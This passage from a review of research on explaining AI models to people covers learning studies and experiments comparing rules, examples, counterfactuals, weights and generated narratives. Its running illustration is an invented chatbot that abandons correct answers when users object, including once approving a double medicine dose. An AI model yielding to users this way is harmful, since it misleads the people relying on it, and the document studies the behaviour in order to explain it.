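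They also criticise the two earlier studies for leaving out students who scored below chance on the learning test. In their own data, only students who learned with symbols scored that low, so excluding them would have favoured symbols, though not by enough to change the results. A test of explanations should not exclude such people either, because an explanation has failed if its reader learns nothing from it.

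Lampinen and McClelland (2018), in *Different Presentations of a Mathematical Concept Can Support Learning in Complementary Ways*, argue that what matters about an example is which of the learner's existing knowledge it calls up, and that concreteness is the wrong property to study. They point out that a student can swap the circle and the diamond throughout the symbol version and every rule remains true. One third and two thirds of a cup do not seem interchangeable, because two thirds is twice as much. A student who has learned with cups may therefore look for objects in the game that count as "one" and "two", and find nothing to tell them apart.

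In their own experiments, they taught adults a system with six elements. Some participants learned it as arithmetic (add the numbers, and subtract 6 if the total is 6 or more), and others by moving an arrow around a hexagon. Both groups learned the basic operation equally well, but each did better than the other on some of the ideas built on it. Teaching both versions and asking people to connect them improved performance for at least some participants, without taking extra time. The argument raises a problem for explaining chatbots. Their answers read like a person's, so an example may lead readers to draw on what they know about people. Someone who sees a chatbot apologise and change its answer may assume that it was persuaded, and expect it to resist bad arguments.

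### Starting with detail and removing it

Learners can also see concrete examples first and abstract ones later. In concreteness fading, a teacher starts with something familiar and removes the detail in steps. A lesson on the number three might go from three apples to a picture of them, then to three dots, three tally marks and finally the numeral 3. The psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed a sequence like this in 1966. The apples give the numeral a meaning, and learners can picture them if they forget what the symbol does. Removing the detail keeps learners from tying the idea to apples.

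McNeil and Fyfe (2012), in *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, tested fading with Kaminski's system. The analysis covered 73 undergraduates at a selective American university. One group learned only with symbols, and another with three concrete versions: cups, pizza slices and tennis balls. The fading group started with the cups, then learned that the Roman numerals I, II and III would stand for them, and finally learned that any symbols would do. All three groups answered 24 practice questions, then took transfer tests immediately, one week later and three weeks later. Each test used a new set of arbitrary objects.

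The fading group averaged 22.85 out of 24 over the three tests, and the other two groups combined averaged 20.03. The concrete group started well behind the symbols group, scoring 16.65 to the symbols group's 21.04, but after three weeks it had reached 19.82 and the difference was no longer significant. An explanation tested only on the day people read it may therefore look worse than it is. Repeated testing could also have helped the concrete group by giving it practice.

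The evidence that fading beats symbols alone is weaker than the main result suggests. The main comparison pooled the symbols group, which averaged about 21, with the lower-scoring concrete group. Scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for one method to outdo another. The fading group saw three different versions of the system, whereas the three concrete versions were all about quantities and remainders, so variety could explain part of the gain.

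Kaminski's students who went from cups to symbols did not benefit, but nobody had shown them which cup matched which symbol. That omission can't explain a later negative result. Jaakkola and Veermans (2018), in *Exploring the effects of concreteness fading across grades in elementary school science education*, taught 127 pupils aged 9 to 12 about electric circuits in a computer simulation. For some pupils the bulbs stayed on the screen, and for others they faded into the abstract symbols for resistors. Pupils who kept the bulbs learned better or took less time, and they did at least as well on transfer.

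Fyfe and Nathan (2018), in *Making "Concreteness Fading" More Concrete as a Theory of Instruction*, admit that the theory is underspecified. Most tests had compared one version of fading with ordinary teaching, so teachers still did not know how many steps to use or how quickly to take them. Fyfe and Nathan define the end point of fading, an idealised representation, as one from which the reader can infer the underlying relation with the least effort. By that definition, a designer cannot tell from a formula alone whether it is idealised, because a short formula that is idealised for an engineer may not be for a loan applicant.

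### Why one example is seldom enough

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed that people can often apply a single example to a new problem but don't notice by themselves that it is relevant. They used a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten found it unaided. Other participants first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About three in ten of these participants solved the puzzle without a hint, and about three quarters solved it after a hint to use the story.

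In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories with the same solution to compare. More people then solved a puzzle about treating a tumour with rays, without a hint, than after a single such story. A single story does not show which of its parts matter, and a reader may remember it as a story about armies. If a second story is about firefighters, the two share only the use of converging forces, and a reader who has put that into words has a principle to apply to the rays.

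Later research also supports comparison for tasks other than this puzzle. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments and found that comparing cases improved learning by about half a standard deviation over alternatives such as studying cases one at a time. The gains were larger when learners looked for similarities and when they received the principle after the comparison rather than before.

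Comparison doesn't work for everyone, as the mixed results of Kaminski's 20 students indicate. The cases also have to differ in the right way. If all the concrete versions involve quantities, comparing them will not reveal that the system doesn't need quantities. But varied examples are harder for beginners. *Effects of Variation and Prior Knowledge on Abstract Concept Learning* (2015) reports an experiment in which less knowledgeable participants learned better from examples that looked alike. Newcomers to a model might therefore do best with similar cases at first and more varied ones later.

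### What self-explaining costs

Comparing examples is one way to make learners work on the material. Another is self-explaining, in which they explain it to themselves as they go. In an experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994), pupils who explained each sentence of a text about blood circulation understood it better than pupils who read it twice.

Self-explaining can also hinder learning, in a way that matters for neural networks. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had people learn to sort items into categories. In some versions of the task, a broad pattern fitted all the items, while in others it fitted most of them and was misleading for the rest. Prompting people to explain made their learning worse when the pattern had exceptions, because they kept looking for a broad pattern and overlooked the cases that broke it.

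Both effects probably have the same cause. An explanation relates a case to something more general, so people trying to explain a case look for general patterns. This helps when the pattern is reliable, as it is in the biology of the heart, and does harm when the pattern holds only most of the time.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The rules that Kaminski's students learned have no exceptions, so a student who knew them could answer every question. A model's tendencies do have exceptions. The invented chatbot that was right about 91, for example, gives way in 60% of disagreements. Someone who knows only this rate does best by always predicting that the chatbot will give way, which is right 60% of the time. Predicting "gives way" in a random 60% of disagreements would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Doing better than 60% requires knowing something about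 the exceptions, which self-explaining makes people overlook.

One example also gives much less information about a model than about a mathematical rule. A single correct sum with the cups shows a rule that always holds, but one conversation with the chatbot, or a comparison of two, cannot show how often the chatbot behaves a certain way.

The transfer tests were also easier than real use because the experimenters told students that the new game followed the rules they had just learned. Nobody tells a user that a conversation about a tax form is another case of what happened with the prime number. Gick and Holyoak's results suggest that users will often fail to notice the connection, even if they could apply the lesson once reminded of it.

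Chatbot users also get different feedback from McNeil and Fyfe's students, who got feedback on questions while they learned the rules. Users see what the chatbot does, so they can check any predictions they make about its behaviour, but they often can't check whether its answers are true. A person who asks whether 91 is prime usually doesn't know, and if the chatbot changes its answer to agree with them, they will take that as confirmation that they were right. Without outside feedback, people could use a chatbot for months and learn to predict what it will do, but not when it will be wrong.

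Finally, a lesson about a model can go out of date because a developer can update the model overnight, while the rules of arithmetic do not change. McNeil and Fyfe treated good performance after three weeks as a success. If an update has removed the model's tendency to give way by then, the people who remember the lesson best will make the most mistakes.

Despite these differences, people who explain neural networks can still use methods from this research that help readers find a pattern, such as comparison. They should probably also include what mathematics lessons can leave out: how often the pattern holds, what the exceptions are and when the explanation may go out of date.

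### A lesson about the chatbot

A lesson for users of the invented chatbot could start with two conversations in which the user asks whether 91 is prime and the chatbot correctly answers that it is not. In one, the user objects, "I'm sure it is", and the chatbot changes its answer. In the other, the user asks it to check again, and it keeps its answer. Learners say what differed. They then see a second pair, in which the chatbot correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then changes its answer when the user insists on Sydney but keeps it when asked to check. The contrast within each pair shows learners that the user's objection leads the chatbot to change its answer, and comparing the pairs shows that this is not limited to questions about prime numbers.

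Learners read the rule only after comparing the four conversations, since Alfieri and colleagues found larger gains when the principle followed the comparison. The rule should include how often the chatbot changes its answer, 60% of the time after an objection and 5% after a request to check, because learners could conclude from the four conversations alone that it always changes its answer after an objection and never after a request to check.

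Learners can then improve their predictions by learning the exceptions. Suppose that a fifth of the disagreements concern medicines, and that the chatbot gives way in only 20% of these but in 70% of the others, which makes 60% overall. Learners who know this will predict that it keeps its answer about medicines and gives way elsewhere. They will be right in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 70% = 72% of disagreements, compared with 60% if they always predict that it gives way. Prompting learners to explain why the chatbot behaves differently with medicines could be useful here, since it would direct their attention to the cases that people tend to ignore.

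Learners then practise on conversations they have not seen. Each conversation stops after the user's reply, and learners predict what the chatbot will do before they see the result. Feedback on single cases could mislead them, because even the best prediction will often be wrong, and learners may abandon a good rule after two misses in a row. A running total over 20 or 30 conversations would be a fairer measure. The feedback should also include whether the chatbot's final answer was true. In some of the practice conversations, the user should be right to object. Otherwise, learners may conclude that every change of answer is a mistake.

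This lesson is an inference from research on learning and has not been tested. Its parts come from experiments on mathematics, puzzles and categories, mostly with students, and the parts may not work together. A fair test would give a second group the same conversations without the comparisons, rule or exceptions, then measure both groups' predictions and reliance on new questions. After each update, the developer could rerun the practice conversations and withdraw the lesson if the rates had changed.

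## Do examples or rules teach people more about a model?

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment was an early attempt to answer this question with simulation tests. They found only two clear benefits. LIME's scores helped people with tabular data such as the income records, and typical examples helped people predict the output for an edited input. Rules had no clear benefit in either form of the test, but with only 32 participants and so many methods, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Later experiments focused on fewer kinds of explanation.

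### Rules and examples about insulin

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) directly compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to take either more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A computer system advised a higher or lower dose based on facts such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature.

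A rule-based explanation gave the condition behind the advice and the condition that would have changed it. In one illustration, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. An example-based explanation for the same advice describes two past days: yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and the lower dose proved correct, and a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and the normal dose proved correct. The researchers invented the system and wrote the explanations, so the experiment didn't involve a neural network.

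In the first of two experiments, 45 people saw rules, examples or no explanation. Each person studied 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted what the system would recommend in 30 new situations and which fact would decide it. A second experiment, with 45 other people, measured how often they followed the advice and how often they chose the right dose. The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation.

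| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding fact | Better (p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .796) |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Rating of own understanding | Higher (p = .001) | No significant difference (p = .283) |
| Following the advice | More often (p = .049) | More often (p < .001) |
| Choosing the right dose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

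Rules taught people which fact mattered, but not what the system would do with it. One reason may be that the situations were easy to guess. People without explanations already named the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. Each rule covered one decision, and six facts could affect the dose, so learners had to piece together the whole policy from 18 separate explanations. A complete list of the rules might have taught them more. Each group also had only 15 people, too few to rule out a moderate improvement in prediction.

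People who read rules thought they understood the system better. But across all participants, people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (r = −.007), and only a weak, non-significant one with how well they named the deciding fact (r = .192).

In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were off. For instance, it advised a lower dose for more than 20 minutes of planned exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. A participant who noticed both thresholds would have known to reject the advice for 18 or 19 minutes of exercise. Participants got feedback on 18 practice decisions, then made 30 more with the advice and explanation in view. Rules stated the system's threshold, but people who saw them did not choose the right dose significantly more often.

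Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more. The evidence is firmer for examples, because the result for rules leaves out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = .068).

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow advice even when it was incorrect. Their measure counted right and wrong advice together, but arithmetic supports their conclusion. People chose between only two doses, so each extra piece of advice they followed added a correct decision if the advice was right and removed one if it was wrong. With explanations, people followed more advice without clearly making more correct decisions, so a good part of the extra advice was probably wrong.

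### Examples from a real network

Two larger studies used real neural networks. In 2023, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit and 665 people to judge whether a review was good, average or bad. Everybody saw the network's answer, which was right for some participants and wrong for others. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others saw one kind of explanation:

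- the three examples from the network's data that it treated as most similar
- the image or review with the most influential parts highlighted
- reasons for the answer, either as sentences about the digit or as lists of the ten most important words for each verdict, with their weights

Cau and colleagues call the last kind deductive. It is the closest of the three to a rule, but it doesn't give conditions under which the network always produces the same answer, so the studies only partly test examples against rules.

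Examples were the most persuasive kind of explanation in both studies, even when the network was wrong. For digits, when the network's uncertainty was low, people who saw examples made fewer correct decisions than people who saw no explanation (p = .002) or highlighting (p = .008). This was mainly because, when the network was wrong, examples cut the odds of a correct decision to about an eighth. Someone with an even chance of identifying the digit without an explanation would have had a chance of about 11% with examples. The deductive explanations also lowered performance when the network's uncertainty was low (p = .034). When its uncertainty was high, no kind of explanation made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

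Participants ranked the digit or review itself as more helpful than the network's answer or the explanation. They may not have noticed how much the examples swayed them.

The result seems to contradict the food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues, in which examples helped people recognise the AI's errors. This may be because the errors were more obvious in the food experiments. It is easy to see that a plate of churros doesn't belong with four pictures of fries, but a badly written 4 may look much like three nines. If this explains the difference, examples help people recognise an error only when people can see that the examples don't match the case.

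These studies show little about how well explanations teach, because each participant made only one decision and had no chance to learn how the network behaves. A person could find examples persuasive at first sight and still learn a lot from seeing fifty of them.

### One value or a range of values

Examples and rules differ in format as well as in how many cases they cover, so a cleaner way to study generality is to keep one kind of explanation and make it cover more cases. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did this with counterfactual explanations. A point counterfactual gives one set of changed values that would have led to a different output. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each value, and any combination within those ranges would have led to a different output.

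In one study, 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten facts, such as living area and year of construction, with help from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Two groups received point or interval counterfactuals, which described a change that would have lowered the model's predicted price by 50,000. Each range in the interval counterfactuals covered a tenth of the full span of the data. A third group received SHAP scores, and a fourth received no explanation.

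In the first part of the experiment, people saw the model's predicted price and the explanation for 20 houses and estimated the true price of each. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly more accurate than those of the group without explanations. The improvement was small, about 0.16 on a standardised scale, and the point group's improvement fell just short of significance (p = .079).

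In the second part, a simulation test, people estimated the true price of 20 more houses and the price the model would predict. They saw both answers and the explanation only after making their estimates for each house. No group did significantly better than any other on either estimate.

In the last part, people chose whether to submit the model's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a gift card. With all ten facts visible, the interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations (p < .01). This difference disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the facts, and every group then relied on the model for most houses.

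Röber and colleagues' claim that these results establish the superiority of intervals is too strong, because the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was just significant for intervals and just short of significance for points, which is poor evidence that intervals are better. The first part measured how well people estimated house prices with the model's help, though Röber and colleagues count it as a measure of how well people understood the model. Only the second part asked people to predict the model's output, and intervals did not help them do that.

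The extra reliance on the model may have been a good thing, since people generally made larger errors with their own estimates than when they followed the model. But the experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether intervals helped people rely on the model more when it was accurate than when it was not.

### Why a range should teach more

A range should still teach people more about the decision boundary, where the model's output changes. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan when the applicant's income minus twice their debts is at least 20,000. For an applicant who earns 38,000 and owes 10,000, the result is 18,000, so the model refuses the loan. With those debts, the boundary is an income of 40,000.

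A point counterfactual gives a single value that would have changed the decision, such as an income of 41,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as any income from 40,000 to 45,000. The table shows how many decisions a reader could work out for nine applicants who each owe 10,000 and whose incomes run from 38,000 to 46,000 in steps of 1,000.

| Explanation | Decisions the reader can work out | If the reader assumes that more income never hurts |
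|---|---|---|
| Point: 41,000 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Range: 40,000 to 45,000 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Rule: income − 2 × debts is at least 20,000 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Strictly, a reader can work out only the refusal at 38,000 and the approval at 41,000 from the point, compared with the refusal and six approvals from the range. But most people would assume that a lender doesn't turn someone down for earning more, and with that assumption they can work out nearly as many cases from the point. The range still narrows the boundary slightly more, to between 38,000 and 40,000 rather than between 38,000 and 41,000.

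A range is therefore most useful when the reader can't safely make such an assumption. For example, very old and very new houses may both cost more than houses from the decades in between. If an explanation shows that the price would have been lower had the house been built in 1965, the reader can't tell whether the same is true of 1985.

Neither the point nor the range applies to an applicant with different debts. Someone who earns 42,000 and owes 12,000 is left with 18,000, so the model refuses them. A reader who relied on the range would wrongly predict an approval, because 42,000 is inside it. The rule gives the right answer because it includes the debts. The interval group may have done no better at predicting the model's prices because each set of ranges belonged to one house, and the next house could differ from it in all ten facts.

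### Examples or a graph

A graph can give more information than a range by showing how the model's output changes across all the values of an input variable. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) compared graphs with examples as ways to explain a model's confidence in its prediction, rather than the prediction itself. The model was a logistic regression that predicted people's incomes in one experiment and whether employees would leave their company in another.

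The examples were tables showing a person's record next to altered versions of it, with the model's confidence for each. In one table, the model was 57.8% confident that a service worker had a low income, but 42.1% if the same person had a skilled specialist job and 30.1% if they were a manager. The graph plotted the model's confidence against one input variable, such as occupation or daily pay.

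Each experiment had 90 participants in three groups, one of which received no explanations. They answered ten questions on which of three people the model would be most confident about. Participants earned one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, and they could reply that they didn't have enough information.

Examples and graphs each led to significantly better scores than no explanation in both experiments. The difference between them was not significant in either experiment (p = .13 and p = .86). However, the explanations stayed on the screen during the questions, and the group without them saw little that could reveal the model's confidence. The scores therefore show that people could use the explanations, but not that they would have remembered anything afterwards.

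Le and colleagues classified 1,112 of the reasons that participants wrote for their answers and found that people who were shown examples often looked for the closest match instead of a trend. In one question, three employees had daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. In the examples, the model was more confident that employees would leave when their pay was lower, so the trend suggested 200. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the pay rate in the example with the highest confidence.

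Other people refused to generalise. In 21 responses, participants who saw examples said they couldn't answer because the people in the question differed from the person in the explanation, for instance in their job. Nobody who saw a graph gave this reason. The objection is sensible, since the applicants with different debts show how a pattern from one record can fail for another. But the trend did hold in this case, so these participants lost points.

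Graphs caused a different difficulty. In 15 responses, people with graphs said that a value in the question lay outside the range the explanation showed, compared with 3 responses from people with examples. Although a graph covers more cases than a table of two or three examples, people still read trends backwards 23 times with graphs, compared with 27 times with examples.

### Removing detail from an explanation

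In *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and colleagues varied the explanations' level of detail but kept their format the same. Students learned which flowers, mushrooms and cacti were dangerous. For each kind, they saw two dangerous examples with an explanation, then classified six new examples without explanations.

The researchers made the explanations more abstract by replacing specific terms with broader ones, such as "water or mud", or by removing facts that made no difference to the classification. One group of students received explanations with both changes, two groups each received explanations with one of the changes, and a fourth received the full explanations.

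Neither using broader terms nor removing facts significantly affected students' accuracy (p = .26 and p = .39, respectively) or confidence. This was a preliminary study with 71 participants, and the explanations came from a logic program rather than a neural network. Saribatur and colleagues suspect that the full explanations were already easy to follow, and that the word "dangerous" led some people to answer cautiously. The result is weak evidence that abstraction makes no difference, but it doesn't support the idea that a more abstract explanation automatically teaches more.

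### How people reason with weights and rules

Explanations that cover every case can differ in how easy they are to use and remember. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people predict a model's output better from rules or from weights, which are numbers that show how strongly and in which direction each input variable affects the output. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason with each.

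The experimenters trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six input variables, then built two simpler models of each network's behaviour. One was a weighted sum, in which the reader multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is positive. The other was a decision tree, a branching set of rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, look at the vinegar taint next". Both matched the network on 90% of the test cases. The experimenters called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so participants couldn't use what they knew about wine.

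In the main experiment, 340 people saw weights, rules or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others, and learned the network's answer after each. For another 40 cases, they tried to change the output by altering one input variable.

People predicted 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases correctly when they could see the rules, but only 63.9% of each when the rules were hidden. People who had learned with weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. Which explanation was better depended on the data and on whether people could see the explanation. Weights were better than rules for people predicting wines from memory (72.3% against 63.9%), while rules were better than weights for people predicting mushrooms with the explanation in view (78.7% against 65.6%). Bin Rawshan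 and colleagues point out that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller and that the mushroom data had fewer straight-line relationships.

An earlier study, in which 24 students thought aloud, helps explain why people remembered weights better. Some students did rough sums, but others ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which way each input variable pushed the output. One student relied mainly on a mushroom's width counting towards one type and its height towards the other. People can remember that much without the display. Students using a tree from memory had to recall the variables in order and the threshold for each, and one compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

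Changing the network's output was harder. For wines, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules, while the difference for mushrooms was not significant. Students in the earlier study often altered the value at the first or last branch of the tree, or repeated an earlier change. The researchers estimate from a computer simulation of participants' reasoning that people with rules repeated earlier changes in about 43% of cases. Following the tree exactly could also fail because the tree only approximates the network, so a value just past the tree's threshold may not be past the network's boundary.

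Every group in the experiment saw explanations at some point, and people also learned from seeing the network's answer after each prediction. It is therefore impossible to tell how much either kind of explanation added to that practice. The researchers excluded another 300 people, nearly half of everyone they recruited, for failing a short comprehension check. The figures therefore leave out people who had trouble reading the displays, apparently a large share of the public.

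The results suggest that, for people who can read them, rules work best as a reference beside the screen, while weights may be better for a lesson that people have to remember. The direction of each weight is enough to understand roughly what pushes a model towards an answer, but finding the exact case in which the answer changes also requires the thresholds.

### Concrete or general, with and without a story

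None of these experiments compared concrete and general explanations both with and without a story, the two distinctions in the example of Dana and the chatbot. Their explanations were conditions, past cases, ranges, graphs, weights and trees, none of which told a story. Even the two past days in the insulin experiment were separate observations with no plot connecting them.

The systems also had little in common with a current language model. They were an invented adviser, a logic program, statistical models and small networks with a fixed set of possible answers. The insulin adviser's entire policy would fit on a card, but any rule for a chatbot would cover only some of its behaviour and would have exceptions. Examples could therefore be more useful than they were in the insulin experiment, because they could show where a rule stops working, or less useful, because two or three cases would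 represent so little of what the chatbot does. These experiments can't show which is more likely, or whether readers would learn more from the same information told as a story.

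## Do stories help people understand a model's decisions?

People generally understand and remember stories better than other prose. *Memory and Comprehension of Narrative Versus Expository Texts* (Mar et al., 2021) combined experiments that compared stories with expository texts such as essays, covering more than 75 samples and over 33,000 people. Readers understood and recalled the stories better by about half a standard deviation, so the average story reader did better than roughly 70% of essay readers.

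The experiments used real stories with events, but a story and an essay rarely contain the same information. Stories tend to be about people with familiar aims, so part of their advantage may come from the subject rather than the plot. The experiments also tested whether people remembered the text, not whether they could use it to make predictions. Someone may remember every detail about Dana, her son and the number 91 and still be unable to predict what the chatbot will do next.

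In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann compared how stories and statistics affect people's estimates over time. They gave people information about invented products, then asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. For some products the information was a statistic, the number of positive reviews in a larger set. For others it was a story, in which one reviewer described what had happened to them. Participants gave one estimate immediately and another a day later. Over that day, the effect of the statistics on people's estimates shrank by 73%, while the effect of the stories shrank by 32%.

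The weaker evidence lasted longer, since one review tells us much less about a product than a count of many. The stories were also more concrete than the statistics, so this comparison can't show whether people remembered the plot or the concrete details. A general story, such as the one about training strengthening the chatbot's tendency to agree, might last as long as Dana's or fade as the percentages did.

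Graeber and colleagues also found that people recalled a story more easily when its content resembled the question. This fits Gick and Holyoak's finding that people often don't notice when an earlier example applies.

### When one case replaces the rate

People who read a story about a model's behaviour may remember the case and forget the base rate, which is how often the behaviour happens overall. The invented chatbot gives way in only 20% of disagreements about medicines. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the chatbot first guesses 50%. Seeing the 20% figure lowers the estimate by 30 points, but reading about a man who talked the chatbot into approving a double dose raises it by 10, to 30%.

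If both effects fade at the average rates that Graeber and colleagues measured, the next day the statistic lowers the estimate by about 8 points and the story raises it by about 7. The estimate is then 49%, about what it would be if the reader had never seen the figure. If the story had been about a typical case, in which the chatbot kept its answer, the same calculation would give about 35%, which is closer to the truth.

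This calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that estimates about chatbots fade like estimates about products. But it suggests that the choice of story matters more than it seems to at first. Writers tend to choose striking cases, which are often rare. It would be safer to choose a typical case and to show people the rate again when they need it, instead of relying on them to remember it.

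### Prose made from scores

Researchers who study explanations of AI often cite the appeal of stories, but most of the texts they test are rationales. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn two kinds of technical explanation into prose. For tables of data, such as loan applications, they gave GPT-4 a person's record and the SHAP scores for a random forest's prediction. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of no more than eight sentences that covered the most important input variables and ended with a summary. For images that a neural network had misclassified, they gave GPT-4 a counterfactual explanation, which identified a part of the picture that changed the network's answer when they blurred it.

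One of the loan texts described a young, unemployed applicant, identified his overdrawn account as the largest influence on the refusal, and listed several others. It reads smoothly, but it lists reasons, and no event in it leads to another. The advantage that Mar and colleagues found for stories may not apply to such a text.

In one survey, 66 people without data science training found that the prose offered a convincing interpretation of a prediction in 93.2% of cases. They didn't see the scores, so this doesn't show that they found the prose more convincing than the scores. In the survey on images, 82 people wrote their own explanation of each error before reading GPT-4's, and they found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 had to guess without the counterfactual explanation, so most of the appeal didn't depend on GPT-4 knowing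 what had changed the network's answer.

Martens and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanations. Another 68 people answered four kinds of question about loan decisions. They answered each kind once with a prose explanation and once with a SHAP chart, each time about a different applicant.

| Task | With prose | With a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the sentence that best summarises the reason for the assessment | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
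| Judge how a change in two input variables would probably affect the decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Make one's own decision about the loan | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the third is not (p = .237). The largest difference is the least surprising because the prompt required the prose to end with a summary. Readers only had to find the option that matched it, whereas people with a chart had to work out a summary themselves. The second task, where the advantage was 16 points, is more informative because it resembles a simulation test.

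This is good evidence that many people can't read a SHAP chart and that sentences help them. But no participant saw the same reasons as a plain list in everyday words, which might have worked just as well, so this isn't evidence that the narrative form itself helps.

### Understanding an explanation and judging an answer

In the last row of the table, prose made no difference to how often people agreed with the model. But the survey had no correct answer for that task, so it can't show whether people decided well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which every decision had a correct answer.

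They assigned 320 people to eight groups of 40. Half the groups judged whether a student would pass a course, and the other half whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some groups saw no reasons for the prediction. Others saw GPT-4o's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons appeared word by word, like a chatbot's reply, to encourage people to read them. After six practice cases, each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

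The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .44), whatever their style, but they did affect reliance. People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The increase with persuasive explanations was not significant, and the extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, and suggest that people may have found the most extreme explanations unconvincing.

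Extra reliance on wrong answers can cancel most of the gain from extra reliance on right ones, as in the invented yes/no task. When Marusich and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right, they similarly found that, with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. They had not planned this analysis, so the pattern needs confirmation.

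The experiment also can't exclude a small change in accuracy. Each style had 80 participants who made 20 decisions apiece, and by a rough calculation, chance could make two such groups differ by about 3 points. If reliance had risen by 5 points whether the model was right or wrong, accuracy would have improved by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

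These results are compatible with those of Martens and colleagues, because understanding an explanation is a different task from judging whether a prediction is right. Someone who reads that a loan was refused mainly because of an overdrawn account can answer questions about the refusal. To judge whether the refusal is a mistake, they need to know something about the applicant that the model missed, or about how much overdrawn accounts matter. The reasons given for the students' predicted grades mostly drew on facts already in the table, so they supported the prediction whether or not it was right and gave people no way to check it.

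The experiments also differed in what they compared and how they produced the text. Martens and colleagues compared prose with a chart that many people couldn't read, and had GPT-4 write the prose by rewording scores from another model. Marusich and colleagues compared prose with nothing, and had GPT-4o write it to explain its own predictions. Neither experiment used stories with events. Marusich and colleagues call their texts narratives, but their neutral prompt only asked for a prediction and an explanation.

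### Text beside charts

Text can also accompany a chart instead of replacing it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, which also appears in the discussion of preferences, 128 people looked at seven visual explanations, both with and without commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol. The visuals included SHAP and LIME scores and a heat map that marked the suspicious area of a circuit board. The commentaries explained how to read each chart and what it meant in that case, so they were neither stories nor, strictly speaking, rationales.

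On five-point scales, participants' rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts. The gain did not differ significantly between local and global explanations but was larger for people who rarely used such charts. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding.

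Other results make it hard to rule out that fluent text raised the ratings without teaching people anything. Each commentary had six parts, and the one for the circuit board was nearly 200 words long. Yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that was not significant (p = .092). They may have needed less time to understand the chart, or they may have skimmed the text and been reassured that it was there.

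The texts also contained information unrelated to reading a chart. The prompt asked for any relevant accuracy improvements, so the commentary on the circuit board mentioned that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Perceived understanding rose most for that chart. Learning that a tool works well gives readers a reason to trust it, but doesn't teach them how to read a heat map. A control group that received only the performance figures would show how much of the effect those figures caused.

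### Reasons that are not in the scores

A generated narrative can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the network or because the text misrepresents the scores. The sample loan text from Martens and colleagues has the second kind of error. It describes the applicant as living in his own house, although his record lists him as renting.

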